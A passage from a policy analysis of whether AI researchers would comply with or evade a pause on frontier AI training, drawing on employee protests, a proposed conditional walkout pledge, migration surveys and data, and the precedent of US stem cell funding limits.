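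Access to senior people doesn't necessarily help an individual objector. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee says that in February they asked Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, how to get the company to stop supplying the Department of Homeland Security. Dean suggested writing to Pichai and the heads of DeepMind and Google Cloud. The employee did so, and eventually left.

If staff can't stop their employer from signing a contract, they probably couldn't stop it from obeying a pause. Researchers who objected to the pause would have to act without the company's data centers. Staff who wanted a reluctant company to comply would also have trouble making it do so.

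Anthropic's dispute is also one of the few cases of a frontier developer openly resisting the American government. Anthropic went to court and continued to operate from San Francisco. A company that objected to a pause might well do the same, though unlike Anthropic, it could not keep training models during the dispute.

### Pacing the Frontier

On July 28, 2026, employees of several AI companies published Pacing the Frontier, which was about the speed of AI development itself. The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance faster than people can understand or control it. They argued that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical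 and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

The signers did not ask for an immediate slowdown or propose a limit on training. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them. He told Beatrice Nolan that "they don't want a pause", only the ability to slow down later (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

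Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day. It had 1,224 a day later, and by August 2 the software developer Simon Willison counted 1,324. The signers included Dario Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic; Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer; and the chief scientists of Meta AI and Thinking Machines. Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google, also signed. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios.

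Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces Andrew Trask's estimate of the share of staff who had signed the letter by the evening of July 28. Trask took the number of employees from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
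| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

These percentages are rough. By another count, OpenAI has only about 4,500 employees, which would raise its share to 7.8%. Google's signers came from the whole company, but the employee count seems to cover only DeepMind, so 1.9% is probably too high for DeepMind alone.

People who develop models were probably more likely to sign than staff overall. If 1,500 of Anthropic's employees did such work and half of its signers were among them, about 18% of that group would have signed. A first-day copy of the signatory list includes at least five people at OpenAI with "pretraining" in their job titles, whose usual work a pause would forbid. It also includes recruiters and salespeople, whose jobs would barely change.

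Most staff didn't sign, even at Anthropic, where the chief executive had. Some of them may still have agreed with the petition, since the count dates from the day of publication, and some people may never sign petitions or may have thought this one too weak. But more than 90% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter about Altman within a few days in 2023, when they believed their own jobs and shares were at stake. Staff don't yet seem to feel anything like the same urgency about pacing.

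The organizers chose their wording to attract a wide range of people. Mowshowitz argues that they got so many signatures by writing about "pacing" instead of a pause, and about preparing to act instead of acting. As a result, the signers hold very different views. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Another OpenAI signer, Vie McCoy, opposed stopping and promised to fight any attempt to "pause forever". Both signed, but they might respond very differently to a two-year halt.

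Signing was also much safer than it had been during the Maven protest, because two employers had officially endorsed the statement. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers (24%) kept their names off the public list. Some probably worked for companies that hadn't endorsed the statement, and others may dislike publicity. A petition for an immediate halt would presumably make more of them nervous than this mild statement did.

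### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Jasmine Wang of OpenAI was among those who signed under their own names. On October 9, OpenAI announced it had dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out".

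All three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with the outside evaluator METR, although talking to METR was his job. The researchers also wrote that what OpenAI said about the dismissals might discourage other staff from openly disagreeing about safety.

Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, because the information in dispute is confidential. An employee can break a confidentiality rule with good intentions, even when the company has legitimate reasons for the rule. No evidence links Wang's dismissal to signing the July statement, which hundreds of OpenAI's employees signed.

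The dispute matters for a pause because inspectors would depend on employees to explain what a company was doing. Someone who has seen colleagues fired after talking to an evaluator may say as little as possible, whatever the official reason for the dismissals. A pause law could protect staff who speak to inspectors, but it would have to define which secrets they may share. Otherwise, an engineer who reported a forbidden training run could face the same accusation.

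### A pledge to stop if enough others do

A pledge would test researchers' willingness to stop more directly than a petition. In *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal that appeared online earlier in 2026, the author suggests that many researchers keep doing work that worries them because they feel powerless to change anything alone. The proposal, which takes some inspiration from biologists' moratorium on mirror life, would let them promise to stop on condition that others stop too. It would work as follows:

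1. A survey asks employees of frontier developers whether they would publicly sign any version of the pledge and, if not, what prevents them.
2. If there is enough interest, a secure website collects pledges. Each person gives a real name and proves where they work, but the site keeps the names secret.
3. The site publishes a running total for each company, without identifying the company.
4. Once at least *N* employees of every company have signed, the site publishes the names, and the signers stop advancing AI capabilities for at least *K* months.

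The author does not specify *N* or *K*. Signers could take a vacation or unpaid leave, walk out against their employer's wishes, or come to work and agree to do only safety research. They could withdraw a pledge if their circumstances changed, and would be expected to if they left the company.

Someone who makes a conditional promise to walk out risks little until others have joined, so no one has to go first. The author thinks the signature totals would be useful even if the walkout never happened, since signers would have agreed to a real personal sacrifice. If hardly anyone signed, that would weaken the argument that the industry can regulate itself.

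The hardest condition to meet is that enough people sign at every company, because one company with few worried employees could prevent the walkout everywhere. The author's provisional list of companies is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Pacing the Frontier's first-day list had 533 signers from Anthropic but only 62 from Meta, and Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was missing. Even if every signer had also made the pledge, Meta would have missed a threshold of 100 per company, and xAI would have missed almost any threshold.

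A lower threshold would be easier to reach but might achieve little. If 50 people stopped work at a company with thousands of employees, managers could reassign the most important tasks, and AI agents could continue much of the coding and monitoring. One reader of the proposal objected that progress might depend more on resources such as data than on researchers. The author replied that most people think the companies still need their researchers, but agreed that the time when a walkout would have a major effect may be ending.

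Dropping the Chinese companies would make agreement easier, but some American researchers might then refuse to sign for fear of helping China catch up. Researchers in China might also risk more than their jobs, because the government could investigate anyone who organized a strike.

Visas would be a particular problem for foreign researchers in the United States. Someone on an H-1B, a common work visa for skilled employees, generally has 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job. If an employer dismissed a signer on the first day of a three-month walkout, that person might have to leave the country before the walkout ended. Others couldn't afford several months without pay, or would worry about their reputation with future employers.

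The names would also be difficult to keep secret. The site would have to confirm that each signer really worked for a frontier developer without alerting the employer, and the author knows of no risk-free way to authenticate a work email address. The initial survey would have a similar problem. It would probably also need approval from a research ethics board, and therefore a university or research organization as a partner. After OpenAI's dismissals, employees might trust such a system even less.

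A legal pause would remove several of these obstacles. Employers would have to stop too, so they would have no reason to punish people for complying, and researchers could usually keep their salaries and visas by moving to permitted work. Anyone willing to risk their job by stopping voluntarily would therefore very probably stop when the law required it. The number of pledges would be a rough minimum for compliance, since most of the people who didn't sign might comply as well.

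### From protesting against an employer to obeying a state

Most of these protesters objected to their employers' decisions, whereas a pause would be a government order. People willing to challenge authority could support that order or resist it. Many of Google's protesters distrusted military uses of AI, and researchers in general have little trust in militaries. If a pause stopped civilian companies but exempted the Pentagon, some of the people most likely to organize would have a strong reason to organize against it.

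OpenAI's staff showed how effective such resistance can be. The board had the legal right to fire Altman, but it couldn't run the company without its employees and reinstated him in less than a week. A government that wanted development to stop would be in a much stronger position, because a refusal to work would help it. Researchers who wanted to defeat a pause would have to continue their work elsewhere or persuade politicians and judges to end it.

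Few people resigned over Maven, which gives some reason to expect compliance with a pause. But most of the 4,000 signers presumably didn't work on Maven, so they could object to it and carry on with work they enjoyed. A pause would take away the usual work of the people it covered. If opponents of a pause resigned at the same rate as the Maven signers, only six out of 2,000 would leave, an estimate that is far too precise and probably too low.

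Applying OpenAI's 90% would be an even bigger mistake, because those employees had a ready-made alternative in the same city. The contrast between the two cases suggests that how many people leave depends heavily on the alternatives they have. One popular research director with a sponsor, a data center and visas for the whole team might do more damage to a pause than a thousand angry researchers with no foreign job offers.

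Protesters could also make it harder for companies to cheat on a pause. The public learned how deeply Google was involved in Maven partly because an insider leaked documents and emails to journalists. A company that secretly continued a forbidden training run would have to hide it from hundreds of employees or trust them all to stay quiet. Some employees at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have already publicly asked for the means to slow AI down. But companies have also learned from Maven. One DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that many Google staff still didn't know about the company's 2026 Pentagon contract, because it had never clearly told them.

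## Where AI researchers say they would move and how many have moved

The employees in these protests could object to their companies' decisions without leaving the country, but researchers who wanted to continue work that a pause had made illegal would probably have to move abroad. One survey has asked AI researchers where they might move, and several databases show where some of them ended up. None of this evidence comes from a ban, but it gives a rough idea of how many people who talk about moving actually move.

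### Where researchers said they might go

The 2019 survey of AI researchers' trust in institutions also covered moving abroad. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) analyzes these answers. The 524 respondents, out of 3,030 people contacted, had published at the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS or ICML. From a list of countries, they selected any that they had a more than 25% chance of moving to for work or study within three years. A longer account, *The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers* (Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), gives the number of respondents who already lived in each country.

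| Country | Share of non-residents who might move there | Respondents already living there |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 58% | 209 |
| United Kingdom | 35% | 54 |
| Canada | 28% | 22 |
| Switzerland | 25% | 22 |
| France | 16% | 25 |
| China | 10% | 21 |
| Singapore | 8% | 3 |

China appealed mainly to people who had grown up there. Of the respondents with a first degree from a Chinese university, 53% thought they might move to China, compared with about 5% of other respondents. The United States and Britain appealed to people from many countries.

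Most researchers, then, would like to live somewhere other than the places where they could most easily continue frontier work during an American pause. Google DeepMind's London office is the main exception. Britain, Canada, Switzerland and France are friendly to the United States and more likely than China to join a pause, and the British prime minister is already seeking an international agreement. If these countries joined, researchers without ties to China would have few attractive places to go.

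Better research opportunities in China might not draw many more researchers there. Zwetsloot and colleagues cite a 2012 survey of 2,314 readers of the journal *Nature*, mostly American and European academics. More than 60% expected China to have the best biological and physical science by 2020, but only 8% said they would relocate there.

Nearly two-thirds of AI researchers living in the United States thought they had a reasonable chance of leaving within three years. The other 37% selected no country, the highest share for any common country of residence. Many respondents were early in their careers, when researchers often change country for a doctorate, a temporary research post or a first permanent job, so those who thought they might leave weren't necessarily unhappy.

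The sample also differs from the people a pause would cover. Of the respondents whose employer was known, 360 worked only in academia and 109 only in industry, and many in the industry group had never trained a frontier model. Zwetsloot and colleagues compared respondents with a random sample of 446 people who hadn't answered and found the two groups similar. But respondents were slightly more likely to be academics, and the most-cited researchers, who are among the people a foreign developer would most like to hire, were slightly less likely to respond.

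### What would make them move

Respondents also selected the factors that mattered to them when they considered moving abroad. Professional opportunities were the most common choice (91%), followed by lifestyle and culture (79%), the political climate (66%) and personal relations such as friends and family (60%). Just under half chose ease of immigration or incentives in the new country, and 24% chose immigration difficulties where they lived.

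At least for people who train frontier models, a pause would reduce professional opportunities in the United States, the factor respondents selected most often. This supports the case that enough researchers would leave to defeat a pause, but less strongly than the 91% figure suggests. Nearly everyone selected professional opportunities, including people who had no plans to move, so the answer does little to distinguish those who would leave from those who would stay. Almost everyone may require a good job before moving, but that job may not be enough to make them move. The survey also didn't ask respondents to weigh the factors against each other, so someone who selected both work and family might still refuse to leave an elderly parent for a better job.

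Zwetsloot and colleagues also describe an earlier survey of people with AI doctorates from American universities, some of whom had chosen to leave the United States. Of those who left, 58% said job opportunities abroad were highly relevant to their decision, 57% said the same of family and friends abroad, and a third mentioned the American immigration system. A pause wouldn't change whether researchers have family abroad, but it could persuade some to leave if they already have relatives there and had stayed in the United States for work.

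Visas could matter more during a pause than they did in 2019, when 69% of respondents in the United States considered visa and immigration problems a serious obstacle to AI research there. Among those with a first degree from another country, 40% said immigration difficulties at the time affected their thinking about moving. If a pause ended jobs that visas depended on, the visa holders would have another reason to leave, although letting them switch to permitted work without reapplying for a visa would remove much of that reason.

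The survey didn't mention a pause, and the choices have changed since 2019. DeepSeek and Moonshot did not exist then, and few respondents could have imagined China as the only place to train the largest models. More of them might consider moving to China now. But they were also imagining an ordinary career move, after which they could visit home and perhaps return to an American job. Both might be much harder for someone who left to evade a pause.

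### How many Chinese-origin researchers left

The Carnegie study of who stayed in the United States is a rough check on the survey. Sheehan and Zhuang took their 100 Chinese-origin researchers from a sample of 675 authors at the 2019 NeurIPS conference, and the survey also drew on people who had published at NeurIPS at about that time. In 2025, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones, and three were in other countries.

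Among Chinese-origin researchers, 53% gave themselves at least a 25% chance of moving to China within three years. If those estimates were accurate, at least 13% of the group should have moved in that time (0.53 × 0.25 ≈ 0.13). Only 10% had moved after six years, or about 5% in three years at a steady rate, so the estimates were at least two and a half times too high. Because the sample was only 100 people, the true six-year share could plausibly be as high as 18%, but even that implies about 9% in three years.

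The comparison is imperfect. The survey's 53% includes Chinese-origin researchers in Europe and elsewhere, who may have been keener to return than those in the United States. The pandemic also began a few months after the survey and made travel to China very difficult for three years, so some people who meant to go may have given up or waited. Nobody has published a comparison of individual respondents' answers with their later moves, although Zwetsloot and colleagues recommended research of this kind and enough time has now passed to do it.

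Of the 87 who stayed, 41 work for American companies, 40 are professors at American universities, and six are finishing doctorates or in temporary research posts. A pause on frontier training would barely affect most of the professors. The study therefore measures retention among Chinese-origin researchers generally, and fewer than half of those who stayed have jobs that a pause might disrupt. We don't know how many of the 41 company employees train frontier models.

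People may also be more likely to leave at the end of a degree than mid-career. A doctoral student at the University of Texas quoted in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* estimated that 70% of the AI researchers around them stay in the United States and 30% return to China. This is one person's impression, but it is compatible with a lower departure rate among established researchers. Companies including Ant Group and Kuaishou had booths at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, hoping to recruit people to return. Most of a frontier developer's experienced staff are past the stage at which moving is easiest, though some still leave. Yao Shunyu, a well-known researcher, moved from OpenAI to the Chinese technology company Tencent, according to KrASIA.

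### What the latest talent data measure

In the newest figures, China's share of AI researchers has grown, mostly because more of its researchers never leave. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, found that of more than 10,000 researchers with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States. In 2022, the shares were 27% and 46%. The share of Chinese-origin researchers who work in China was 37% in a smaller 2019 sample, 57% in 2022 and 69% in 2025.

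The figures compare where researchers took their first degree with where they work now, so they can't show whether the change comes from people returning to China. Someone who studied in Beijing, spent ten years at Google and then went back is counted the same way as someone who never left. Carnegie attributes the change partly to plentiful AI jobs in China and partly to tighter American visa rules, which would keep some people from going abroad.

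Two of the report's other figures could also be mistaken for counts of recent moves. One is a ratio of 30 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every American-origin researcher in China, down from 46 to 1 in 2022. The ratio counts researchers living abroad, whenever they moved, and excludes Chinese researchers who have gone home. But IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) presents it as one researcher moving from the United States to China for every 30 Chinese researchers working in America.

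The other is a "net gain" of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025. This seems to be the number of sampled researchers who work there minus the number who took their first degree there. The United States had 34% of the workers and 13% of the first degrees, and the difference of 21 percentage points comes to about 2,100 people in a sample slightly larger than 10,000. The gain therefore built up over whole careers and would fall only slowly even if many researchers began leaving now.

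Carnegie also reports that 89% of researchers with American first degrees work in the United States, compared with retention rates of 77% for South Korea and 60% for Europe. Some of the other 11% are probably foreign students who went home after an American degree. Zwetsloot and colleagues warn that using first degrees to guess nationality could misclassify up to 20% of AI researchers.

Fewer AI researchers and developers are also moving to the United States. Arrivals are 89% lower than in 2017, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). They fell by 80% in the latest year alone, which implies that they were already about 45% below the 2017 level the year before. Fortune (2026) reported that more AI researchers were still entering the country than leaving it, but that could change if arrivals keep falling.

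A pause would probably reduce arrivals further. In the 2019 survey, 58% of non-residents thought they might move to the United States, and frontier work presumably attracted some of them. A new graduate in Shanghai who would have gone to OpenAI might join Moonshot instead. That person would not be counted among researchers leaving America, but would still strengthen a developer outside the pause. They would bring much less know-how than someone who had worked at an American company.

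Studies that count returns to China mostly cover other fields or unusual groups. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* describes a Stanford study of 1.2 million scholars, which found that the number of ethnically Chinese scientists moving from overseas institutions to Chinese ones rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. These figures cover every field and every country the scientists returned from. The number of Chinese scientists working abroad also grew greatly over those years, so the share who returned rose much less than the count did.

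*DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (Johnston and Zegart, 2026) followed the careers of DeepSeek's contributors. Of those who had worked or studied in more than one country, 70.3% ended up in China. This figure doesn't estimate how many Chinese researchers return from America, because a sample of contributors to a Chinese company will include many people who live in China. Only 13 contributors had spent five or more years in the United States, and most of them went back. Time in the United States didn't predict whether someone would stay, which is a small reason to doubt that long residence alone would keep researchers there during a pause, though 13 people is a tiny group. The 80 contributors with any American affiliation were the most accomplished group in the sample, with an average of 4,108 citations each.

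### American scientists since 2025

Recent changes in American science policy resemble a pause more closely than ordinary career moves do. In early 2025 the Trump administration began canceling research grants, cutting staff at science agencies and tightening visa rules. These measures made much research harder to do in the United States without forbidding it, while other governments offered scientists money to do it elsewhere. Surveys asked scientists whether they would leave, and some figures now show how many did.

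The most widely quoted number comes from a *Nature* poll from March 2025. According to Eos, a science magazine, 75.3% of about 1,600 respondents said they were considering leaving the United States because of the disruption. Readers chose whether to take part, and those already looking at jobs abroad had more reason to respond than those who were content. The roughly 1,200 who said yes were about 0.06% of the roughly two million researchers in the country.

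The publisher Elsevier found a lower figure in a broader survey of more than 3,000 researchers worldwide. Chemistry World's *Researchers in the US much more likely to consider moving abroad* reports that 40% of those in the United States were considering moving to another country in the next two years, compared with 29% globally. The US share had risen by 16 percentage points in three years, from about 24% before the cuts. It is fairly normal for researchers to consider moving, so only the increase is much use for judging the effect of policy.

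Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) had a better sample in *Before the Exodus?*. They were already studying how biomedical laboratories are managed when the cuts began, so they had a list of doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers who weren't selected for having complaints. In March 2025 they asked these people how likely they were to stay in the United States, and how likely they had felt they were to stay six months earlier. Among the 916 who answered, the share likely to stay fell by 21 percentage points between the two dates. The response rate was only 8.3%, and people can misremember their earlier feelings. Azoulay and colleagues caution that it "remains to be seen" whether the intentions will fully turn into departures.

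The best figures on departures come from physics. Each winter the American Institute of Physics asks people who completed doctorates in the previous academic year where they live. Mulvey (2026), in *More US Trained Physics PhDs are Leaving the US*, reports that 16% of non-citizens who graduated in 2023–24 were abroad the following winter, compared with 29% of those who graduated a year later, the largest one-year rise in the 30 years of data. Among US citizens, the share rose from 5% to almost 12% over two years. It was 9% in the middle year, according to Zhang (2026), a reporter at the institute, and that year's graduates had finished before the administration took office. More than half of the increase therefore came too early for the cuts to explain much of it.

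Mulvey compares these departures with the biomedical survey, in which the share of young scientists who said they were likely to stay had fallen by about 31 percentage points among non-citizens and 16 among citizens. In physics, the share living abroad rose by 13 points among non-citizens and about three among citizens in the year when policy changed. On this rough comparison, the rise in departures was about two-fifths as large as the fall in intentions to stay for non-citizens, and about one-fifth as large for citizens.

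The fields differ, and a fall in the number of people who feel likely to stay doesn't mean the rest all plan to leave. Others may also leave after their first winter. Still, these figures suggest that policy can change behavior quickly, especially among people who are free to work in another country and less secure where they are. New graduates have to find a job anyway, so they are much more mobile than a researcher with a house and a senior post at Anthropic. Some of the non-citizens may also have left because they lost the right to stay, whether or not they wanted to continue their research.

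Estimates for scientists as a whole are much less precise. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Meet the researchers leaving the US because of Trump's funding cuts*, describes an ecologist who moved to Helsinki after delays to federal grants, but says the national change can't be quantified. ITIF, a technology think tank, cites a 2026 survey by the news site STAT in which 13% of 1,000 researchers funded by the National Institutes of Health said their labs had lost people to other countries because of funding changes. This figure counts labs that lost anyone, so the share of people who left could be much smaller. If every lab had ten members and each affected lab lost one, about 1.3% of the people would have left.

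Even fewer seem to have gone to China. L. Rafael Reif, a former president of MIT, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that at least 85 American researchers had joined Chinese institutions since the beginning of 2024, according to a summary by Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site. The figure probably covers mostly prominent people, whose moves are easiest to notice.

### Why considering a move overstates leaving

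People can consider moving without committing to it, and they can consider several countries at once. The 2019 survey let respondents select five, though they could move to only one at a time. Telling a pollster that you might leave is also a way to complain about the government, especially when the poll question mentions the disruption.

Fewer people take the next steps, which require more effort. *Scientific Talent in America* (2026), from AAU, an association of American research universities, reports that scientists based in the United States submitted 32% more applications for jobs abroad in early 2025 than a year earlier. This increase is substantial but far smaller than one would expect if three-quarters of scientists had seriously begun looking for the first time.

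Most of those who apply can't go, because there are too few jobs. Aix-Marseille University in France received 300 applications from the United States for a program with money for 15 researchers. Scientific American's *Dozens of countries are trying to lure U.S. scientists abroad* says the pilot of a Europe-wide recruitment program, open to researchers from any country, will fund only hundreds of them, fewer than the number in *Nature*'s poll who were considering leaving. By February 2026, *Nature* reported in a headline that "dozens" would move to France, according to AAU's (2026) list of press coverage.

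The same limit would apply to AI researchers during a pause, but it might not be as strict. European universities have small budgets and fill permanent posts slowly. A Chinese AI company that suddenly had the chance to hire 50 people from OpenAI and Anthropic could probably find the money within weeks, and a government might help. Chips would limit the company more than money would. It would also have little reason to hire everyone who wanted to come, and would choose the people whose knowledge it lacked.

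A researcher with a job offer abroad still faces the practical problems of moving. Most AI researchers would also have a weaker financial reason to leave than the scientists did. Finnish employers had long struggled to attract Americans because they couldn't match American salaries, and frontier AI salaries are far higher than scientists' salaries. A professor whose grant has disappeared may have little to lose by moving to Helsinki, but an engineer whose training run the government has stopped might still earn a very large salary doing safety work in San Francisco.

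### Why past stay rates may understate leaving

A scientist who lost a federal grant could still try to continue working at home by applying to a foundation, finding a richer university or waiting for another administration, and courts and Congress reversed some of the cuts. During a pause, no employer in the country could legally offer frontier training work. For researchers who cared mainly about that work, the difference between staying and moving abroad would be greater than it was for most scientists after the cuts.

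The 87% stay rate between 2019 and 2025, when frontier work was legal, may overstate how many would stay during a pause. The data don't distinguish people who stayed for that work from people who stayed for their families, and a pause would affect only the first group's reasons for staying.

A rough estimate of how many researchers might leave for China starts with the 2019 conference authors who worked at American institutions, 27% of whom had taken their first degree in China. The same share of the 5,000 people covered by the hypothetical pause described earlier would be 1,350. If 10% of that group leave for Chinese institutions every six years, about 47 would go in two years without a pause. If a pause raised that rate by the same proportion as departures among non-citizen physics graduates rose in one year, from 16% to 29%, about 84 would go. The rate would have to rise more than fourfold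 for 200 to leave, which is roughly the number who wrote the DeepSeek R1 paper.

In the middle case, only about 37 people would move because of the pause, but the 47 who would have returned anyway would also take know-how to developers that were still training models. A government trying to keep that know-how at home would have to worry about both groups and would find it hard to tell them apart. Restricting everyone of Chinese origin would be unfair to the great majority who had no plans to leave, and could push some of them to go.

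These numbers depend on assumptions that could easily be wrong. Published authors may not resemble frontier staff, and five of the ten people who returned became professors, who might never have joined a frontier project. The physics graduates were responding to visas and a poor job market as well as to cuts in research. Researchers from other countries might also leave for Britain or Singapore if those countries stayed outside the pause. The calculation is mainly useful for showing that dozens of experienced researchers could leave even at a low departure rate, and that a mass exodus would require researchers to behave very differently from those in the records so far.

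The effect of departures also depends on how quickly researchers move. Kenneth Long, an American physicist, moved to France in February 2026 through a recruitment program that had opened ten months earlier, although he already knew the region from years of working at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. If AI researchers took a similar time to find a job, get a visa and move, a short pause would end before many of them had started work abroad. During a longer pause, they might arrive after Chinese developers had closed much of the gap by themselves.

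## What scientists did when other fields were restricted

Governments have sometimes restricted a line of research because they objected to the work itself. Such restrictions are more like a development pause than general cuts to science budgets are. The best-studied example is American research on human embryonic stem cells after 2001. In other fields, scientists have halted risky work themselves, sometimes under pressure from funders. Most of these researchers could legally continue at home if they found funding, and none of them needed a very large data center.

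### American stem cell research after 2001

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, and scientists hoped to use them to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. A team at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them from human embryos in 1998. Scientists study these cells in lines, which are populations that keep renewing themselves, and deriving a new line normally destroyed an embryo. On August 9, 2001, President Bush limited federal funding to research on lines that already existed. Federal grants paid for most basic biomedical research at American universities. However, federal law still allowed scientists to derive and study new lines with money from companies, donors or states.

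Stem cell researchers had to keep work that was ineligible for federal funding separate from anything the federal government had paid for. Arnold Kriegstein, who ran a stem cell institute at the University of California, San Francisco, said in Capitol Weekly's *Study sees stem-cell gold rush* that this forced his university to develop new facilities. Some states banned parts of the research while others funded it, most notably California, where voters in November 2004 approved $3 billion over ten years.

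Politicians had feared an exodus from the start. Roger Pedersen, a well-known stem cell scientist, left San Francisco for Britain in 2001 and blamed political uncertainty, although he had decided to leave before Bush announced the policy. Aaron Levine, then a doctoral student at Princeton, surveyed more than 360 American stem cell scientists in fall 2005 to find out whether others would follow. A few months later he surveyed 1,029 biomedical scientists in less controversial fields.

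*Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists* (Levine, 2006) compares job offers to stem cell scientists with those to scientists in other fields. According to extracts in California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006), heads of stem cell laboratories were 1.6 times as likely as other laboratory heads to have received a job offer in the past year, and 5.3 times as likely to have received one from abroad. About 12% had offers from both inside and outside the country, 7.5 times the rate in other fields. California accounted for 34% of stem cell scientists' offers but only 11% of other scientists' offers.

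A job offer doesn't show that a scientist wants to move. Stem cell research was also fashionable, so employers might have competed for its scientists even without restrictions. BioEdge's *Are Stem Cell Scientists Migrating?* pointed out that Levine found too few foreign offers to draw firm conclusions. Levine told Capitol Weekly that most scientists would prefer to stay in the country.

The survey also found that 34% of stem cell laboratory heads thought they were likely to leave their institution within three or four years, compared with 21% in other fields (Levine, 2006, *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*). Working in a state with restrictive laws raised a stem cell scientist's expected likelihood of leaving by about one point on a ten-point scale. But when asked which of eight factors would matter most in a decision to move, 37% of laboratory heads chose the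 strength of the network of collaborators and only 15% chose state funding for stem cell research. Like OpenAI's staff in 2023, they cared a great deal about who they would work with.

Levine's *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* (2010) later compared the appeal of two rising competitors, China and Singapore. China attracted American scientists from across biomedicine, but almost all of them belonged to the Chinese diaspora. Singapore appealed more specifically to stem cell scientists. It had some of the world's most liberal stem cell laws, and California Healthline's *Singapore Draws Stem Cell Researchers* reported that two deans from the University of California, San Diego, had accepted posts there.

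The finding about China matches what AI researchers said about the country in 2019. It also suggests that a government trying to enforce an AI pause should watch small, rich countries that recruit in English and can get chips. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022) also found that returns from the United States to China rose steadily, so the diaspora's choices can change.

### How many stem cell scientists moved

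A later study tracked actual moves from 1998 to 2008 using MEDLINE, a database of biomedical papers. The researchers counted a move when the address on a scientist's papers changed to a different city. They used the words in titles and abstracts to sort American scientists into four groups:

- scientists who worked on human embryonic stem cells, whom the 2001 policy affected directly
- scientists who worked on embryonic stem cells but not human embryos
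- other stem cell scientists
- life scientists who had never written about stem cells or published with anyone who had

The last group shows how scientists' movements were changing regardless of the funding limit. The two middle groups' work was more similar to that of the affected scientists, but the limit didn't apply to them.

Until 2002, human embryonic stem cell scientists who moved were about as likely to go abroad as other life scientists who moved. Their rate of going abroad jumped in 2003, soon fell back, and was lower than the other group's after 2005. The 2003 difference wasn't statistically significant in the main comparison, although a spike also appeared when they were compared only with other stem cell scientists.

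The evidence for California's influence was stronger. About 5% of the affected scientists who moved in 2003 went there. That share rose to 12% in 2006, then returned to the usual 7%. Those already in California also became less likely to leave. The researchers concluded that changes in the law had a minor but noticeable effect on where scientists moved, and that state support had probably prevented a larger exodus.

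These percentages don't show how many scientists moved, because they cover only those who did. If the policy had doubled the number of moves without changing where scientists went, the percentages would have stayed the same. The researchers also could identify human embryonic stem cell scientists only from their papers, so they missed anyone who gave up the subject before publishing on it. The study is therefore better evidence of where determined scientists went than of how many scientists stopped.

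Many of the scientists who went to California moved before the state had paid out the money it had promised. Lawsuits delayed the first grants, worth $12.1 million, until April 2006. A country that wanted to recruit AI researchers during a pause might similarly attract some of them before it had finished building the data centers.

### What happened to the research

Restrictions can reduce research even if nobody leaves. In *An International Gap in Human ES Cell Research* (2006), Owen-Smith and McCormick warned that the United States was falling behind other countries in stem cell publications. In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Furman, Murray and Stern tried to measure how much of this gap the policy had caused. They counted papers citing 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells. They compared these with papers citing early work on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes,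 which scientists discovered at about the same time and no government restricted.

American output after the policy was 35% to 40% lower than expected. The shortfall was about 59% in 2002 and 2003 but 29% from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically significant. Elite universities recovered best because they could raise private money. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 that had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers with both American and foreign authors also held up better than papers by Americans alone. State grants explain little of the early recovery because most of that money had not yet arrived.

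A count over a longer period shows almost no American loss. In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) found that Americans contributed 34% of human embryonic stem cell papers from 1999 to 2010, compared with 34% for RNA interference and 29% for other stem cell research. This conflicts less with the earlier estimate than it seems to. Most of these papers came out after 2003, when American research was already recovering, so the bad years hardly affect the total.

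Bush's policy mainly affected the derivation of new stem cell lines. *Differential Impact of Science Policy* (Moon and Cho, 2014) examined this work separately and found that the American share of derivation papers fell from 25% in 1998–2001 to 14% (five of 36) in 2002–05, then rose to 27% in 2006–08. With so few papers, the exact size of the fall is unreliable. Meanwhile, the American share of research on how stem cells turn into other cell types, which scientists could do with approved lines, kept rising.

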